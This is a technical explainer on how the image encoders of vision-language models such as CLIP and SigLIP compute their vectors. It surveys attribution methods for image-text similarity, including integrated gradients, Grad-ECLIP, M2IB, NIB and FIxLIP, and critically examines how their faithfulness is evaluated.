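# Interpreting the visual features of image encoders in vision-language models

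## What an image encoder computes

A vision-language model is a neural network that handles pictures and text together. Some of these models pick the photograph that best fits a caption, and others answer questions about a photograph in full sentences. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes three recurring components: a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism for passing information between the two. The image encoder (Vo's "visual encoder") turns the picture into vectors, or lists of numbers. The rest of the system gets information about the picture only through those vectors.

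Much of the work on interpreting image encoders concerns two families, CLIP (OpenAI, 2021) and SigLIP (Google DeepMind, 2023, revised in 2025). Their developers train them on captioned images from the web without choosing what the numbers in their vectors represent, so researchers have to find out afterwards which visual features an encoder has learned. A visual feature is a pattern in images to which some part of the encoder responds.

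The example used throughout is a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a brown dog standing on grass. Beside the dog is a white board with the word CAFE painted on it in black, but the photograph doesn't show a café.

### Patches, tokens and the running sum

CLIP and SigLIP mostly use a vision transformer as their image encoder. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network designed for sequences of words, to sequences of square image patches. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into patches of $P \times P$ pixels, yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches. CLIP's largest vision transformer uses $P = 14$, so the dog photograph becomes a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches.

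Each patch is $14 \times 14$ pixels in three colours, which makes 588 numbers. The encoder multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector of length $D$ (1,024 in the size known as "Large"), then adds a learned vector for the patch's position in the grid. The result is the patch token. Without the position vector, the network would have no record of where a patch came from. The encoder also puts a class token, written [CLS], at the front of the sequence, which brings the total to 257 tokens. The class token corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image.

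The tokens then go through a stack of layers, 24 of them in the Large size. Writing $\mathbf{z}_\ell$ for all the tokens after layer $\ell$, each layer computes

$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell .$$

Layer normalisation (LN) rescales each token to a standard size. Multi-head self-attention (MSA) moves information between tokens. The MLP, a small two-stage network, works on each token separately. In the Large size, it computes 4,096 intermediate numbers for each token, which people usually call the encoder's neurons.

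Attention works through several heads in parallel, 16 in the Large size. A head computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key, and the comparison gives what *DeepViT* (2021) and most other papers call the attention map:

$$A_h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(Q_h K_h^\top / \sqrt{d}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of a key vector, and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to one. The row for a patch on the dog's ear holds 257 weights, one per token. The head sums the value vectors using these weights and passes the result to the ear's token. An attention map shows how heavily the head weighted each token, but not what information it copied or whether that information affected the output.

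The plus signs in the layer equations matter a good deal for interpretation. Neither step overwrites a token; each adds something to it. If $\mathbf{a}_\ell$ and $\mathbf{m}_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention step and the MLP step in layer $\ell$, then after $L$ layers

$$\mathbf{z}_L = \mathbf{z}_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (\mathbf{a}_\ell + \mathbf{m}_\ell).$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. With 24 layers it has 49 terms, and one can ask what each term contributed. (The terms are not independent, though. Every layer computes its own from the sum so far, so taking one out changes the later ones.)

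Attention spans the whole image from the first layer on. By the middle of the network, the token that initially encoded the dog's ear may hold information about the grass or the board, so a patch token's position in the grid is only weak evidence of its content.

### One vector for the whole picture

To compare a picture with a caption, the system needs a single vector. CLIP's vision transformers take the class token from the last layer, normalise it, multiply it by a learned projection matrix $W$ and scale the result to length one:

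$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{W\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_L^{\mathrm{[CLS]}})}{\lVert W\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_L^{\mathrm{[CLS]}})\rVert}.$$

This $\mathbf{u}$ is the image embedding.

SigLIP has no class token, mainly because of a hardware constraint. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) pointed out that Google's TPU chips pad the number of tokens to a multiple of 128, so adding a class token as the 257th token could increase memory use by up to 50%. They tried averaging the patch tokens and attention pooling, which *Language-Driven Representation Learning for Robotics* (2023) describes as cross-attention with a learned query. One trained query vector, the same for all images, is used to compute the weights for summing the patch tokens. All the variants performed about equally well, and the team chose attention pooling. This choice matters for interpretation because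 a method that follows [CLS] through CLIP layer by layer has no corresponding token to follow in SigLIP before the final pooling step.

### Training on captions

The image encoder learns alongside a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The image-text score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. For an image $I$, a text $T$, an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$,

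$$s(I, T) = \cos\big(f(I), g(T)\big) = \frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(T)\rVert}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1. Once both vectors have length one, it is simply their dot product $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs in batches of 32,768. Within a batch of $N$ pairs there are $N^2$ possible pairings, of which $N$ are real. Training raises the scores of the real pairs and lowers the others (this is what "contrastive" means) by minimising

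$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,\mathbf{u}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i}}\right).$$

The left-hand term measures how well the model picks the right caption for an image from all captions in the batch, and the right-hand term measures how well it picks the right image for a caption from all images in the batch. The multiplier $t$ is also learned.

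Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the competition within the batch by a separate yes-or-no question for each pairing. With $z_{ij} = 1$ for a real pair and $-1$ otherwise, SigLIP minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j+b)}}.$$

The bias $b$ starts at −10 and $t$ at 10, so an unrelated pair with a cosine near zero starts with a match probability of about 1 in 22,000. That is close to the true rate in a large batch, where each image has one right caption among tens of thousands. (The equation printed in the SigLIP paper has the opposite sign on $b$. The paper's pseudocode has it as above, and only that sign makes sense of a starting value of −10.)

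Both losses count every other caption in the batch as wrong, even if another photograph in the batch also shows a dog. To lower the loss, the encoder has to pick up whatever distinguishes the dog photograph's caption from the rest, which can include the surroundings or a written word. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP had learned to read text in images without being trained specifically to do so. The embedding may well, then, contain some information about the board reading CAFE.

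The score also has a somewhat different meaning under the two losses. When CLIP chooses a caption for an image, only the differences between the scores matter, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the softmax over captions unchanged. SigLIP's loss gives each image-caption pair its own probability. In practice this difference often disappears. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that people who classify images with SigLIP typically apply a softmax to its scores over the candidate captions, and $b$ cancels in that softmax.

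Small differences in cosine similarity can become large differences in probability. Suppose the dog photograph scores 0.27 with "a dog on grass" and 0.24 with "a café". At $t = 100$, the ceiling that Radford and colleagues put on the multiplier, the softmax gives 95% and 5%. Adding a third caption would change the 95% but not the 0.27, so anyone who explains a model's output must first fix the explanation target, the single number to account for.

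### Two uses of the same encoder

Search and classification use the image embedding. Systems that write answers about pictures usually skip the pooling and pass the encoder's patch tokens through a connecting module to a language model. This design doesn't use the text encoder or compute an image-text score, so explanations of that score don't apply to it.

Patch tokens are not obviously suited to this purpose, because the loss in CLIP's vision transformers depends only on the class token. The patch tokens that leave the last layer receive no training signal, and patch tokens affect the loss only through what the class token copied from them in earlier layers. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) trained the patch tokens directly. It attached a text decoder to the tokens before pooling and trained it to write captions and locate the objects that a caption mentions. For the last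 fifth of training, it also replaced half of the patches with blanks and trained the encoder to match, at those positions, the output of a slowly updated copy of itself that received the full image. Results about patch tokens in CLIP may therefore not carry over to SigLIP 2, even though the two designs are similar.

In both uses, the encoder processes the image before any question arrives, so the dog photograph gets the same vectors whether the user wants the breed of the dog or the word on the board. Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, regard this as a serious limitation and show leading models failing to separate the objects in a picture from the text written in it. They built a version of SigLIP that receives the question along with the patches. On MMVP, a benchmark of similar-looking image pairs that differ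 in some detail, its accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 37.0% for the ordinary SigLIP model of the same size and resolution. Some of this gap may come from training, because the new version also trained on about 16 million additional image-question-answer examples.

### Where in this picture, and what across pictures

Explanations of an encoder are of two kinds. Feature attribution takes one image and one number, such as the image's similarity to a caption, and scores each region of the image by its contribution to that number. For the dog photograph and the caption "a café", it might attribute most of the similarity to the board. Concept analysis takes a part of the encoder, such as a neuron or a direction in its vectors, and identifies what that part responds to across many images, such as dogs or lettering. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn such directions from data,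 are a tool for concept analysis. *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between local explanations, which concern one sample, and global explanations, which concern a whole dataset.

Finding which part of an image affected a score is a separate problem from finding which visual features the encoder responds to. A map that highlights the board doesn't show whether the encoder responded to the letters, the white rectangle or the contrast with the grass. A neuron that responds to lettering in ten thousand images may have had no effect on this particular score. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) calls its attribution research "orthogonal" to concept-based work on CLIP, which seems right.

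Researchers use standard attribution methods to explain a single number, such as an image-text score. An image embedding is a vector of several hundred unlabeled numbers, so they need to choose a single target number before applying these methods to it.

### Gradients, integrated gradients and masking

The explanation target is a function $F(x)$, where $x$ is the list of pixel values. The attribution that takes the least compute is the gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the target changes when pixel $i$ changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel.

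A well-known problem with gradients is that they can be zero even when the output depends on the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example $F(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x,\, 0)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the output being 1 rather than 0. The same could happen in an image encoder. If an image contains more than enough evidence of a dog, small changes to the dog may not change the score, so the gradient would attribute none of the score to the dog.

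Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and collects gradients all the way from one to the other:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The method fades the photograph in from black, averages the gradient with respect to pixel $i$ over the fade, and multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is ½ and the total change is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the output. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, and summing them over the pixels in a patch gives a score for the patch.

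Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that accumulate gradients along a single path, integrated gradients is the only one that always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. This result is narrower than it may seem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews this proof and later ones like it, and points out that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. For $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which one could switch the inputs on, splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

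The baseline also causes a problem. A pixel that is black in the photograph has $x_i = x'_i$, so its attribution is exactly zero whatever the encoder does with it. On the dog photograph, the black letters of CAFE therefore receive no attribution, while the white board around them still can. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the target is close to zero. A black image tends to meet this condition for a classifier, but its cosine with the caption "a café" need not be close to zero, so one should compute that cosine before reading the attributions as shares of the score.

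Masking doesn't require gradients. It involves covering a region, running the encoder again and recording how far the target falls. In the notation of Baniecki and colleagues, a masked image keeps the original $x_i$ for every patch $i$ in a chosen set $M$ and uses a baseline value $b_i$ for all other patches. Masking measures an actual change in the output, but covering one region at a time can miss redundant evidence. If either the dog's head or its body is enough to keep the target high, covering just one of them has little effect, so neither seems to matter. Testing every combination of patches would reveal the redundancy, but 256 patches have $2^{256}$ combinations, so practical methods have to sample.

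### Insertion and deletion tests

Two attribution methods will often produce different maps for the same picture, and looking at the maps does not reveal which one is faithful to the network. A map that lights up the dog may look right to a person and still be wrong about the encoder. *RISE* (2018) proposed two automatic tests that researchers still use widely. Rank the patches (or pixels) by attribution, and let $T_k$ be the top $k$ of $K$. Then

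$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F(x \text{ without } T_k), \qquad \mathrm{Insertion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F(\text{only } T_k \text{ of } x),$$

with a baseline filling whatever is missing. Each is, in effect, the area under a curve. If the map has found the regions that matter, the target collapses early under deletion and rises early under insertion, so a good map has low deletion and high insertion. *RISE* used the probability of a class as $F$; for CLIP the image-text score can take its place.

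Published deletion and insertion scores need careful comparison because conventions differ. *DAVE* (2026) removes the least important pixels first, so a larger area under its deletion curve is better. *DEX-AR* (2026) fills removed pixels with the average colour of the dataset, whereas *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) starts insertion from zeros or a blurred copy of the image, and warns that curves from models with differently calibrated outputs are not directly comparable. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains its attribution method on the two metrics themselves, so a good score is much weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score from a method that was not optimised for them.

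The deeper problem is that masked images are unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this in 2017, before *RISE*. The mask can also leak information, since a grey mask that exactly covers a dog still has the dog's outline.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 image classifier, using more than 2,000 photographs from ImageNet (a standard labelled collection). They varied only what replaced the deleted pixels, such as black, the mean colour, noise or shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods under deletion changed with the replacement, both for the ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer.

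A linear model is enough to see why the choice of filling can determine which attribution method scores best. If $F(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, then setting pixel $i$ to zero removes $w_i x_i$, so the best possible ranking is by gradient times pixel value. Integrated gradients with a black baseline computes the same quantity for a linear model. If deletion instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel, the output shifts by $w_i/2$ on average, and the best ranking depends on the gradient alone.

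Rankings under insertion were much more stable, but that is probably not a point in its favor. Insertion starts from an image that is all filling, and Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score builds up while the image is still far from anything the network trained on. They interpret this to mean that the test rewards maps that quickly bring the image closer to the training data. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had already preferred deletion on similar grounds, since deletion starts from the real photograph and stays near it for longer.

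Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing fillings they tried, including inpainting with a generative model, both removed the information and kept the image ordinary. For most images made entirely of filling, the classifier still confidently predicted a class. They propose filling with an artificial image optimised to make the network's second-to-last layer output zeros. They report a better trade-off between these two goals, but each network needs its own image.

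How far this applies to CLIP and SigLIP is less certain. Both were trained on all kinds of web images, presumably including many flat graphics, so a grey rectangle may be closer to their training data than to an ImageNet classifier's. Still, Baniecki and colleagues, who work on CLIP and SigLIP 2, treat heavily masked inputs as out of distribution, and their method can give more weight to versions of the image with most patches visible.

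## Explaining why an image and a text match

Once someone has picked a caption, the image-text score is a ready explanation target for any standard attribution method. Write $\mathbf{t}$ for the text vector, scaled to length one (no relation to the multiplier $t$ in the training losses), and $\mathbf{u}(x)$ for the image embedding. The score is $\mathbf{u}(x)\cdot\mathbf{t}$. The encoder's Jacobian $J$ is the table of derivatives $\partial u_k/\partial x_i$, with a row for each coordinate of the embedding and a column for each pixel value, and

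$$\nabla_x\big(\mathbf{u}(x)\cdot\mathbf{t}\big)=J^\top\mathbf{t}.$$

The caption enters this formula only as a set of weights on the rows of $J$, so the map shows only changes in the image embedding along $\mathbf{t}$. Painting over the word CAFE might move the embedding a long way, but if it moves at right angles to the vector for "a dog on grass", the board scores zero in that caption's map. The formula is also linear in $\mathbf{t}$, so if one text vector is the sum of two others, its gradient map is the sum of their maps.

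### Grad-ECLIP

*Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the gradient back only as far as the last attention layer, rather than all the way to the pixels. That layer is the last place where [CLS] receives anything from the patches.

1. Attention gives [CLS] the vector $\mathbf{o}=\sum_i a_i\mathbf{v}_i$, where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the value vector of patch $i$ and $a_i$ is its softmax weight.
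2. A short backward pass gives $\mathbf{w}=\partial s/\partial\mathbf{o}$, the sensitivity of the score $s$ to each coordinate of $\mathbf{o}$.
3. Treating the score as linear in $\mathbf{o}$ gives $s\approx\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{o}=\sum_i a_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$, which is a sum with one term per patch.
4. A looser weight $\lambda_i$ replaces $a_i$, and negative values become zero: $H_i=\max(0,\ \lambda_i\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$.

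Zhao and colleagues loosen the weights because the softmax in CLIP is extremely sparse, and a map made with the true weights looks like the raw attention map. They take the query-key comparisons before the softmax and rescale them to run from 0 to 1 across the image. If three patches have comparisons of 8, 5 and 2, the softmax gives them weights of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, while the loosened weights are 1, 0.5 and 0. The map therefore gives the middle patch half the weight of the top patch, even though the middle patch supplied under 5% of what attention copied.

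The derivation also differs from the actual model in that it omits the last layer's MLP and computes the attention with a single head instead of several. With the original heads, the maps also highlight some of the object's surroundings. Zhao and colleagues prefer the single-head maps because they concentrate on the object that the text names, but the encoder may have used the surroundings too.

The faithfulness test used insertion and deletion on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder and the correct class name as the text. Each of 100 steps added or removed 0.5% of the pixels, and classification accuracy was averaged over the steps. Under deletion, where lower is better, Grad-ECLIP scored 0.246 and the next-best method 0.285. Under insertion, Grad-ECLIP scored 0.384, effectively tied with the 0.383 of CLIP Surgery, a method that compares patches directly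 with the text. Giving every patch the same weight in step 4 worsened the scores only slightly, to 0.254 for deletion and 0.372 for insertion, so most of the method's performance seems to come from $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i$.

The gap was much wider in the pointing game, which measures how often the highest point of a map falls on the labelled object. Grad-ECLIP scored 89.0% and CLIP Surgery scored 57.6%. Zhao and colleagues themselves note that good localisation isn't the same as faithfulness.

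They also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image. Accuracy was 67.6% without the maps and 80.0% with them. Practice may account for some of the gain, because everyone did the questions without maps first. The reported p-value of 0.032 also matches a one-sided test, and the two-sided value would be about 0.07.

On 60 photographs, the map for a phrase such as "young horse" was close to the sum of the maps for "young" and "horse", with a cosine similarity of 0.975 for matching adjective-noun pairs. In a picture of a horse that was not white, "white" highlighted nothing, but "white horse" highlighted the horse. Zhao and colleagues infer that CLIP breaks a phrase into parts and adds up how well each part matches the image.

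That inference needs some care. For a given image, $\lambda_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ don't depend on the text, and $\mathbf{w}$ is linear in $\mathbf{t}$, so before step 4 removes the negative values, the maps must add up whenever the text vectors do. The result may therefore mostly reflect that the text encoder places "young horse" near the sum of "young" and "horse".

The same problem affects their study of attributes, which used 50 rendered scenes of coloured solids. Maps for colour words agreed best with the true outlines of the objects (an average cosine of 0.665), followed by shape (0.596), material (0.577), size (0.465) and location (0.276). Adding "left" to "sphere" didn't change the agreement with the outline. If the text encoder gives "left sphere" nearly the same vector as "sphere", the maps would be nearly identical whatever the image encoder represents, so this result doesn't show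 that the image encoder fails to represent left and right.

### Putting a price on information

Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) present a method called M2IB in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*. It adds noise to the activations inside the encoder and looks for the places where the image-text match score depends on a clean signal.

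Let $z$ be the activations at a chosen layer and $g$ the rest of the encoder. M2IB gives each entry of $z$ its own dial $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and replaces $z$ by

$$Z=\lambda\odot z+\sigma(1-\lambda)\odot\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its strength and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. At $\lambda=1$ the entry passes through untouched, and at $\lambda=0$ only noise is left. For each image and text, the method then adjusts the dials to maximise

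$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\cos(g(Z),\mathbf{t})\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z\mid x)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The first term rewards a high image-text score. The second penalizes information using the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the noisy activations are from standard noise and grows without limit as the noise disappears. The map shows how much information gets through at each position after the noise levels have been optimized. The method needs no class label because the text vector replaces the label used in the older, single-modality version.

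$\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of information. Nearly everything passes when it is very small, and almost nothing does when it is very large. Between these extremes, lowering $\beta$ enlarges the highlighted area, so the size of that area depends on $\beta$ as well as on the encoder. Wang and colleagues noticed that M2IB sometimes marks only part of an object, such as a piece of a bridge, and suspect that the model may rely on just that piece, but a smaller $\beta$ would have marked more of the bridge.

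They chose $\beta$, $\sigma$ and the layer with a test called ROAR+, which erases the highlighted parts from the training examples, fine-tunes CLIP on what remains and measures how much its loss increases. For images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web pictures, M2IB's score ranged from 5.63 to 12.72 over the 27 combinations they tried. In the final comparison M2IB scored 10.59 and the best alternative 7.66, so the choice of settings can affect the score more than the choice of method.

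Two lighter tests don't need retraining. Both multiply the image by its map, which leaves only the highlighted parts. *Confidence drop* is the average fall in the image-text score, and *confidence increase* is the share of pairs whose score goes up. The two measures need to be read together, because a map that highlights the entire image at full strength would get a perfect drop of zero but also an increase of zero. On Conceptual Captions, M2IB's average drop was 1.11, almost the same as the 1.12 of RISE, which relies on random masks. Its increase of 41.6% was the highest of the six methods. Zhao and colleagues later found that M2IB scored 0.363 on deletion, well behind their own method's 0.246, though they used a different CLIP encoder from the one Wang and colleagues had tuned it for.

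*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), removes both the price and the randomness. In their method, NIB, a single dial scales all the activations at once, the noise shrinks to zero, and position $i$ gets the attribution

$$A_i=\sum_c z_{ic}\int_0^1\frac{\partial \cos\big(g(\lambda z),\mathbf{t}\big)}{\partial(\lambda z_{ic})}\,d\lambda,$$

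summed over the channels $c$. Although Zhu and colleagues derive it from information theory, this is integrated gradients at a hidden layer with a baseline of zero. It has the completeness property, and it can assign negative values, which M2IB's divergence can't.

NIB did better than M2IB on the drop test for images on all three datasets. Its score, where lower is better, was 0.94 against 1.12 on Conceptual Captions, but the two nearly tied on Flickr8k (1.450 against 1.473). NIB was also at least two to three times as fast, depending on the dataset. Zhu and colleagues describe NIB's 53.1% confidence increase on ImageNet images as the highest, but RISE scored 54% in their results. Users of NIB still have to choose a layer, and the choice affects the score. On ImageNet images, the default, layer 9, gave a drop of 0.90, while layer 3 gave 0.69.

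### Which word goes with which region

Grad-ECLIP, M2IB and NIB produce one map for the image and, optionally, one for the text. These explanations are *first-order*, meaning that each patch and each word gets its own number. But the score is a sum of products between coordinates of the image embedding and the text vector, so a patch's contribution depends on the words.

Take the dog photograph and a caption that mentions a dog and a board. Suppose the rows below stand for the words "dog" and "board", the columns for the two regions, and each entry for what a word and a region jointly add to the score:

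$$\begin{pmatrix}0.10&0\\0&0.10\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0.05\\0.05&0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

In the left matrix, each word matches its own object, while in the right matrix the model doesn't distinguish which word goes with which object. Both matrices give 0.10 to each region and 0.10 to each word, so their first-order maps are identical. Telling the two cases apart requires a *second-order* explanation, which gives a number for each pair of region and word.

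Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, get these numbers by extending integrated gradients to two inputs. Let $a$ be the image, $b$ the text, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ their baselines, a black image and a string of padding tokens. With encoders $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{h}$ and score $f(a,b)=\mathbf{g}(a)\cdot\mathbf{h}(b)$, they start from

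$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b).$$

This is the part of the score that needs both inputs at once. It equals a double integral of the mixed second derivative of $f$, along a path from the black image to the photograph and another from the padding to the caption. Since neither encoder receives anything from the other, the double integral splits into a product of two single ones. Each is an *integrated Jacobian*, the average Jacobian of one encoder along its path:

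$$\bar J^{a}_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k\big(r_a+\alpha(a-r_a)\big)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The attribution to input $i$ of the image and input $j$ of the text is then

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k \bar J^{a}_{ki}\,\bar J^{b}_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j .$$

Summing over the channels of each patch and each token gives one number for every patch-token pair. Mapping the numbers for "dog" onto the image shows where that word matches. One can also draw a box around the dog to see which words match that region.

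The entries sum exactly to the four-term expression. This sum approximates the score only if the other three terms are near zero, which a black baseline doesn't guarantee. In practice, Moeller and colleagues compute attributions for hidden activations in the second-to-last layer, averaging over 50 points on the path, because going back to the pixels takes a lot of computation. By that layer, attention has mixed information between patches, so the attributions correspond only loosely to locations in the image.

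They tested the method on photographs with labelled boxes, checking whether the attributions of an object's name fell in the object's box. On about 3,500 image-caption pairs from the COCO dataset, the strongest patch for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was inside the box 79.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a simpler second-order gradient method. Removing patches in order of attribution also lowered the score faster than random removal (an area of 16.3 versus 20.5). The four alternatives did no better than 20.2.

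The box results depend on the model as well as the method. A ViT-B/16 trained on the open LAION dataset scored only 63.3%, but further training on COCO captions, without any box annotations, raised this to 83.2%. When Moeller and colleagues sorted the bad failures in three models by hand, about half came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where the same objects keep appearing together. A low score on an image could therefore mean that the encoder actually uses the bathroom to recognise the sink.

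### FIxLIP

Baniecki and colleagues obtain pair scores by masking. Their method, FIxLIP, treats patches and text tokens as players in a cooperative game. The value $\nu(M)$ of a set of players $M$ is the image-text score when only those patches and tokens are visible. FIxLIP then looks for the simple formula

$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

that comes closest to the real scores over all possible masks. Here $e_i$ is the contribution of one token and $e_{ij}$ what two of them add jointly. Closeness means the smallest average squared error when every token stays visible with probability $p$, independently of the others.

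The best-fitting $e_{ij}$ are weighted Banzhaf interactions, from game theory. Each is an average of the four-term difference that Moeller and colleagues start from, over random choices of which other words and patches are visible. If, for one such choice, the score is 0.27 with both the word "dog" and the dog's patch visible, 0.20 with only the word, 0.19 with only the patch and 0.18 with neither, the difference is $0.27-0.20-0.19+0.18=0.06$.

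Setting $p=0.5$ gives all masks equal weight. At $p=0.7$, the typical masked image keeps 70% of its patches. The main reason to prefer this scheme to the better-known Shapley interactions is that it lets you control how heavily the inputs are masked.

Speed is another reason to mask each token independently. An encoder with 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens give 226 players and $226\times225/2=25{,}425$ pairs. Of these, $196\times30=5{,}880$ join a patch to a text token, 19,110 join two patches and 435 join two text tokens. Fitting a coefficient for every pair takes very many scores. Independent masking makes it possible to mask images and texts separately, then combine every masked image with every masked text. With a thousand of each, 2,000 encoder runs give a million scores, though these carry less information than a million independent scores would. Baniecki and colleagues measured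 a speed-up of over 20 times in running the model and about 5 times for the whole procedure. They don't know whether Shapley weights can be split up in this way. Even with the speed-up, they use shortcuts for large inputs, such as fitting only the 2,556 pairs among the 72 most important tokens.

Their version of the pointing game combines four ImageNet photographs into one picture and pairs it with a text that names one to four of the objects. An explanation scores well if the interactions between a word and the photograph it describes are positive and those with the other photographs are negative. The results below are averages over 500 inputs for CLIP's ViT-B/32, where a random explanation scores 0.25.

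| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Grad-ECLIP could not succeed with four objects because it produces one map for all four words, so Baniecki and colleagues present the game as a sanity check. The comparison between the two second-order methods is more informative. Integrated Jacobians do better than the other method whenever the text names more than one object.

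FIxLIP outperforms the other attribution methods on insertion and deletion over 1,000 COCO pairs. It is also best at predicting the ranking of randomly masked inputs, where the others reach a correlation of only about 0.5. This is to be expected, because FIxLIP fits its coefficients to the scores of masked inputs, which these tests also measure. Baniecki and colleagues think the integrated Jacobians do badly here because they leave out single-token effects and pairs within the image or within the text. That seems plausible. Redundancy between the dog's head and its body, for instance, is an interaction between patches, which a table of patch-word pairs does not include.

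FIxLIP also found an unexpected match in one example, where the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch of the photograph showing the word "dollar".

### Maps inherited from related texts

Given a photograph of a dog and the text "cat", many attribution methods will highlight the dog. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, trace this to the geometry of the text vectors. They found that the cosine between the vectors of ImageNet's 1,000 class names was never zero for any pair and averaged 0.59.

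Suppose, then, that the vectors for "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.6. The cat vector splits into a part along the dog vector and a part at right angles to it:

$$\mathbf{t}_{\text{cat}}=0.6\,\mathbf{t}_{\text{dog}}+0.8\,\mathbf{n},$$

where $\mathbf{n}$ has length one and is orthogonal to $\mathbf{t}_{\text{dog}}$. For any attribution method that is linear in the text vector, the maps split in the same way:

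$$V_{\text{cat}}=0.6\,V_{\text{dog}}+0.8\,V_{\mathbf{n}}.$$

If the patch on the dog's head scores 0.5 in the dog map and 0 in the map for $\mathbf{n}$, it scores 0.3 in the cat map. Software that stretches every map to the same colour range would make the dog and cat maps look identical.

It is less clear how much of the problem this explains. The second term can cancel the first. For example, if the same patch scored −0.375 in the map for $\mathbf{n}$, the cat map would be zero there. Bilgiç and colleagues define a hallucinated map as one whose average is at least as high as that of the map for the object present. At a cosine of 0.6, inheritance alone can't produce such a map, since it supplies only 60% of the dog map. The rest would have to come from $\mathbf{n}$, which represents whatever distinguishes "cat" from "dog".

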